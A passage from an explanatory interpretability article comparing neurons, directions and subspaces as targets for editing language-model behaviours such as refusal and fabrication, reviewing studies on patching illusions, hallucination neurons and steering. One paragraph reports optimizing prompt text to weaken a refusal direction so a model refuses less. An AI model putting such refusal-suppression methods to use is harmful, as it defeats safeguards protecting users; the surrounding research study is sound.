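Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the value for an input of 5 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had changed the input to 5. But neither unit in v normally carries the signal to the output. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the edit transfers it to the second, which is normally inactive.

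Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to someone. The right completion is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They trained directions that carry information about the order of the names and patched them between sentences with opposite orders. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

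| Patched activity | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in one MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its output-null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its output-null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer did not help, so the layer probably does not carry this information in normal use. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, which makes it a much better candidate for a signal the model uses.

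In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such effects are facts about distributed representations rather than illusions, and that the test can reject good directions. In the small network, even the third unit fails their version of the test. Removing the output-null part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The unit fails because this vector is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. If we rescale it, the output is 5. Because the network has a single output, all directions that affect the output become the same direction once we remove their output-null parts, so we cannot use this network to tell whether the test is too strict.

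Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large reduction in preference can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference for it falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues consider a 50% reduction important because models often spread a signal over several components, and three such effects together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

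Both sides agree that an edit can work this way. The edit may still be useful to someone who only wants to control the behavior. But it puts the model in a state that ordinary inputs never produce, such as (3, 2, 1) in the small network, so the model may behave unpredictably on new inputs. Such edits also make counting directions less informative, because training can find more directions that control a behavior than the model uses.

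Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this problem for refusal by testing whether changing the prompt could change activity along one of their independent directions. They optimized extra text to reduce that activity, and the model then refused less often. Prompts can therefore change activity along this direction, but because the text was optimized to do so, the result does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary conversations.

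## How to tell which kind of target a behavior offers

A count of the directions that control a behavior can overstate how many the model uses, and a poor search for neurons can make a concentrated behavior look widely distributed. To decide whether to edit neurons, a direction or a subspace, we therefore need several experiments with different weaknesses:

1. Define the behavior, and choose measures of what the edit should leave unchanged.
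2. Edit increasing numbers of neurons, and compare the effect with that of matched random neurons.
3. Edit increasing numbers of directions, and compare the effect with that of random directions.
4. For both kinds of target, test whether the edit can induce the behavior as well as suppress it.
5. Repeat the best edits in contexts that played no part in finding them.
6. Check whether the rest of the model compensates for the edit.

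Hallucination neurons are a good example to work through, because other researchers have checked the original claim about them closely.

### The original claim about hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. For each hidden MLP unit j, they calculated

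‖hⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖m‖

which compares the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the stream with the length of the layer's whole output. They averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer, such as a name, separately from the rest of the response.

They then trained a linear probe to predict from these ratios whether an answer was false. Its loss included a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. They classified the neurons with positive weights, which contributed more to false answers, as hallucination neurons.

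In six models, probes that used the hallucination neurons classified answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, 14 to 20 percentage points better than probes that used equally many random neurons. They were also 7 to 17 points better on biomedical questions. Results were less consistent on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. On these questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination neurons gave 43% accuracy, compared with 51% for the random neurons.

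Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information in a prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and carry out harmful instructions. Suppressing them generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance, and that making up an answer is one form of it. If so, the neurons are a poor target for changing fabrication alone, though a developer might welcome most of the side effects of suppressing them.

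### Measuring the behavior and the side effects

A measure of the behavior has to register the change the edit is meant to cause. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so their accuracy score could not show whether an edit had turned fabrications into admissions of ignorance. Counting correct answers, fabrications and refusals separately would show this.

Side effects need to be measured separately, on data that was not used to choose the edit. Gao and colleagues set the strength of their penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This is a sensible way to avoid selecting neurons whose suppression harms the model, but trivia accuracy after suppression will then probably understate the damage.

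Selectivity also looks stronger in the data used to find it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited several claimed similarities between brains and language models, using 17 models from five families. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from other text by about six standard deviations in the data used to select them, but by about two in new data.

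No list of side effects is complete. For example, the code units that Armstrong and colleagues zeroed seemed specific to code until the researchers tested math problems written in English. Cavus and colleagues did not test any other abilities after their edits, and they call testing them the most important follow-up for anyone who wants to use such edits.

### Effect against the number of neurons

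To find out whether a few neurons control a behavior, we can rank neurons by their estimated influence, edit the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot the change in the behavior. If a few are enough, the curve rises steeply and then levels off. We also need a curve for random neurons from the same layers, with similar average contributions to the output, because removing any active neuron can impair the model somewhat. Testing many random sets of each size is better than testing one, since their effects vary.

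In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for residual stream coordinates that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 grammatical patterns. Zeroing the top 1% had a fairly specific effect, lowering the models' accuracy at recognizing grammatical sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random coordinates. They chose the coordinates on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. Replacing activations with their averages also lowered accuracy more than the random control did, so the gap is probably not just due to zeroing a few unusually large coordinates.

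Results for individual models varied widely around the average, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. The sets were also large. Even the smallest size tested, 0.5%, is more than 400 coordinates in Gemma 3 4B. The experiment shows that the choice of coordinates matters, but not that a handful would be enough.

Zeroing random neurons reproduces most of the accuracy loss from zeroing hallucination neurons. In the trivia test that Cavus and colleagues ran on Gemma 3 4B, zeroing the hallucination neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and zeroing random ones lowered it by 1.4. The difference is about 5 correct answers out of 500.

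The drop is reported as statistically significant, but the test compared the edited model with the intact one. An edit that only causes general damage could pass this test. Showing that the effect is specific would have required testing the difference between editing the hallucination neurons and editing the random ones.

The second experiment gives even less support for an effect specific to hallucination neurons. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, zeroing seven of these neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 0.486 to 0.477. Zeroing random neurons instead raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large.

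A flat curve does not rule out a small target either, because the neuron ranking may have missed it. When Wu and colleagues ranked language-selective neurons by estimated influence on the model's loss, zeroing the Chinese ones hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English ones reliably hurt English more in only five. When they ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, zeroing each language's neurons reliably hurt that language more in seven of nine models.

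The ranking can also determine what kind of neurons researchers find. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons for a linear relationship with a number's size, each responded either more strongly or less strongly as the number grew. Selecting with a criterion that allowed other kinds of relationship revealed neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. It is therefore worth making the plot with at least two rankings.

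### Whether other neurons would do as well

The comparison with random neurons is one of five diagnostics that Cavus and colleagues propose. The other four test whether the selection could easily have produced a different set of neurons.

The penalty in the original method makes this a real concern. Suppose two neurons have identical activity and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, and it is still ½ + ½ = 1 if the weight is split equally. When real neurons are nearly identical, chance differences in the data can therefore determine which one the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would instead lead the probe to split the weight, because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1.

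Cavus and colleagues therefore checked how many selected neurons had activity that correlated above 0.7, in absolute value, with that of an unselected neuron. They repeated the selection on resampled data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets, dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared in either set. They also checked how many selected neurons ranked equally high in a dense probe, which uses the squared penalty. The results for Gemma 3 4B were:

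| Questions | Neurons selected | Highly correlated with another | Overlap after resampling | Also at the top of the dense ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 were highly correlated with others. At an overlap of 0.47, two sets of ten neurons would share about six. All of these results crossed the warning thresholds that Cavus and colleagues had set, which they describe as rough guidelines.

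The correlations are the hardest result to interpret. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 hidden MLP units, and perhaps most of them are closely correlated with at least one other. Cavus and colleagues do not report how common this is among ordinary neurons. The unstable selection and the disagreement with the dense ranking are better evidence that the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary.

The fifth diagnostic compares neurons across datasets and models. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets.

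Neurons can fail these diagnostics and still be useful for editing. If many neurons carry the same signal, the developer may just need to edit more of them, or edit a direction they all contribute to. But neurons with correlated activity can have different effects, because their output vectors can point in different directions. A more informative control would be to edit the neurons whose activity correlates with that of the selected neurons, instead of the selected neurons themselves. Cavus and colleagues propose this experiment but have not yet done it.

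### Effect against the number of directions

For directions, the equivalent plot shows how well an edit works as the number of directions grows. Wang and colleagues made such plots for refusal, counting only coherent responses as successes. At any point on the plot, a bad choice of layer or edit strength can make a good direction look useless.

Wu and colleagues found that such choices could create a trend that wasn't there. They computed directions for concepts such as Paris and added them to the residual stream. With the same raw strength in every model, larger models in the Qwen3 family seemed easier to steer. But the same raw strength could mean a push of anywhere from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations, depending on the model. They therefore set the strength as a fraction c of that length:

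x ← x + c‖x‖d/‖d‖

A direction counted as successful only if it passed three tests. The Paris direction had to make words related to Paris more likely relative to words related to Tokyo. The Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to have no such effect.

At one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25% to 88% across five Qwen3 models, with no consistent pattern. When the researchers chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. Steering still worked in every model. The trend with model size was no longer statistically significant, but a moderate increase remains possible.

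The audit also found that forcing the most selective neuron for a concept to a fixed activation damaged the text without producing the concept, while using a direction did produce it. Single neurons can still provide a good direction, since Shone and Dunlap steered successfully with the output vectors of neurons that they had not chosen by selectivity alone.

Only one of the four findings that Wu and colleagues audited held in all 17 models under every analysis: a linear readout could estimate a city's latitude and longitude, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance. Testing this finding required no choice of neurons or steering strength, so there were fewer possible sources of error. It is also the least informative finding about editing, because a model may not use the location information that researchers can read from it.

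The three tests show that adding a direction can induce a concept, but not that removing it would suppress the concept. Edits that can suppress a behavior but not induce it are also common, since almost any damaging edit will suppress a behavior that requires coherent text. Testing both induction and suppression helps distinguish control from damage. In both of the models that Cavus and colleagues edited, accuracy fell whether they doubled the hallucination neurons' activations or zeroed them. We would expect this from damage, although a change in how often the models refused could also explain part of it.

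A developer could run the same comparison with the persona vector for hallucination, adding it and projecting it out on the questions used for the neurons. If adding the vector increased fabrications and projecting it out reduced them, but editing the neurons did not have both effects, the direction would be the better target, even if the neurons predicted fabrications equally well.

### Testing a direction in new contexts

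A readout can identify a variable in every context even if no single direction works in all of them. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna et al., 2020) introduced two measures that distinguish this case from one where a single direction does work in every context.

Cross-condition generalization performance is a linear readout's accuracy in conditions it wasn't trained on. In the earlier example of tone and context, we could train a readout to tell high tones from low ones in one context and test it in the other. We would then swap the contexts and average the two accuracies.

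The parallelism score compares the directions themselves. For each context, we take the vector from the low tone to the high tone. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With more conditions, the score is the average over all pairs of these vectors. The conditions on one side can be matched with those on the other in several ways, and Bernardi and colleagues use the matching that gives the highest score.

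The table shows both measures for reading the tone from each of four small populations. The readout's weights are the difference between the two training conditions. With slight noise assumed, a condition that falls exactly on the threshold counts as half right.

| Neurons | Linear readout trained in both contexts | Cross-condition generalization | Parallelism score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 100% | 100% | 1 |
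| a, b and ab | 100% | 88% | 0.71 |
| One neuron for each condition | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| b and XOR | 75% at best | 0% | −1 |

With one neuron for each condition, a readout trained in the first context relies on two neurons that are silent in the second. When the neurons instead encode b and XOR, the neuron that indicates a high tone in the first context indicates a low tone in the second, so the readout is always wrong in the second.

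Partial reversals occur in real data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* trained a readout to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The readout was right 73% of the time for the position of the prey the person had chosen, but only 32% of the time for the unchosen prey. Accuracy reliably below 50% suggests that the direction has reversed, so a steering vector from the first context would push the variable the wrong way in the second.

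Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas while monkeys learned how to respond to four images. The rules for all four images changed together without warning, creating two contexts. Shortly after an image appeared, a readout of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex identified the context about 90% of the time when it was trained on every condition, but did no better than chance on conditions left out of training. Before the image appeared, readouts of context generalized to left-out conditions in all three areas.

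Cross-condition performance for context was also lower before the monkeys made errors, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the area. Ordinary decoding fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, so the two measures may differ mainly in how noisy they were. In a summary of the study under the same title, Walters (2020) notes that trials from the same context happen close together, so a readout of context might partly detect time. The contexts alternated many times in each experiment, which makes a slow drift in activity a less likely explanation.

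Neither measure changes if we rotate the activity, so they can show whether one direction works across contexts, but not whether that direction lies along a single neuron or spreads over thousands.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to learn whether made-up words such as "baf" and "teq" went with "left" or "right", and occasionally all the answers reversed. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer correctly for the other words before it has seen their new answers.

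Zeng and Wang compared sessions where models made this inference with sessions where they did not. Just before the model answered, cross-condition performance for context was 0.09 higher in the sessions with inference, and the parallelism score was 0.08 higher. The difference in cross-condition performance was larger in later layers, at 0.155.

But a model may not use a direction well even if the direction generalizes. Cross-condition performance for context was already about 90% before the next word appeared, even in sessions without inference. The models had context information in a form that transferred between conditions but did not reliably use it to reverse their answers.

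Zeng and Wang also trained models to make the corresponding difference vectors more parallel, without training them to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the training sorted activations by the true context, correct response and reward, so it also gave the models information about the task. A control that used the same labels without encouraging parallel vectors would help separate the effect of that information from the effect of making the vectors more parallel. Adding the context direction to a model's activations as it runs would more directly test whether that direction is a good target.

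### Hallucination neurons in new contexts

The evidence on whether hallucination neurons generalize seems contradictory. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on biomedical questions. Its AUROC was 0.87, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet separate searches on the two datasets found mostly different neurons.

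Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much worse transfer. They trained probes on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and only 0.563 on the others.

The choice of tasks could explain much of this difference. Cavus and colleagues used three sets of short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi also used tasks such as labelling the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgments and finding vulnerabilities in code, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. But choosing the wrong sentiment label is quite different from inventing a fact. The neurons may therefore generalize across topics but not across kinds of error, which is another reason to define the behavior narrowly at the start.

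Both studies measured detection in new contexts. To test an edit, researchers would have to suppress the neurons found with trivia questions and count fabrications, correct answers and refusals on medical questions.

### When the rest of the model compensates

An edit may have little effect because its target does not matter, or because other components make up for the loss. Suppose component A adds 3 to an answer's score and a later component, B, adds 1. B's contribution depends on A's output and rises to 3 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the score only from 4 to 3, although A normally supplies three quarters of it.

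We can detect this by removing A while holding B at its original value of 1. The score falls to 1, so A's direct contribution was 3 and B compensated for 2 of it. Removing both lowers the score to 0, so someone who wants to suppress the behavior would have to edit both.

Some compensation can happen without a backup component. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. If the stream is (3, 4), rescaling it to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an edit sets the first coordinate to zero, rescaling gives (0, 1), so the second coordinate has a larger effect on the layer than before.

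Compensation may become apparent only when an edit removes several targets together, as when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features. A developer who trains the model further after an edit should also repeat the tests, because training can rebuild the behavior elsewhere.

These checks have limits. Holding later components at their old values creates a combination of activations that the model would not normally produce. Changes in later components can also cancel out. If one later component adds 2 to compensate and another loses 2 because it depended on A, the total effect will equal the direct effect, and comparing them will not reveal the compensation.

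Zeroing hallucination neurons has a small effect, possibly because many of them have highly correlated partners that compensate. A simple test would be to zero the partners as well. If this changed the number of correct answers or fabrications much more than zeroing an equally large random set, the original set was too small. Otherwise, the neurons probably have little specific influence on the behavior.

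### Reading the results together

So far, the evidence on hallucination neurons does not fit what we would expect if a few neurons controlled fabrication. These neurons predict false answers well, but the audit found that intervening on them had little more effect than intervening on random neurons, and the selection of neurons was unstable. Only the experiments on directions and new contexts can show whether fabrication depends on one direction, on several, or on different directions in different contexts.

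The table gives the results that would suggest each kind of target. Real behaviors may fall between the columns.

| Test | Few neurons | One direction | Several directions | Context-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More neurons | Large effect from a few, much smaller from matched random ones | Effect grows slowly | Effect grows slowly | Curve or best neurons differ between contexts |
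| More directions | One may be enough, close to the neurons' combined output | One is enough, and more add little | Effect grows, then levels off after several | A set that works in one context fails in another |
| Inducing and suppressing | The same few neurons do both | The same direction does both | One may induce the behavior, but suppressing it takes several | Both work only in some contexts |
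| New contexts | The same neurons work | Cross-condition generalization is high and parallelism is near 1 | The same subspace works | Cross-condition generalization is near or below chance, and parallelism is low or negative |
| Compensation | Little after editing the full set | Little after removing the direction | Other directions compensate if only one is removed | Amount differs between contexts |
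| Edit to try | Scale those neurons | Steer along the direction or project it out | Project out the subspace | Choose the edit by context, or edit an earlier layer |
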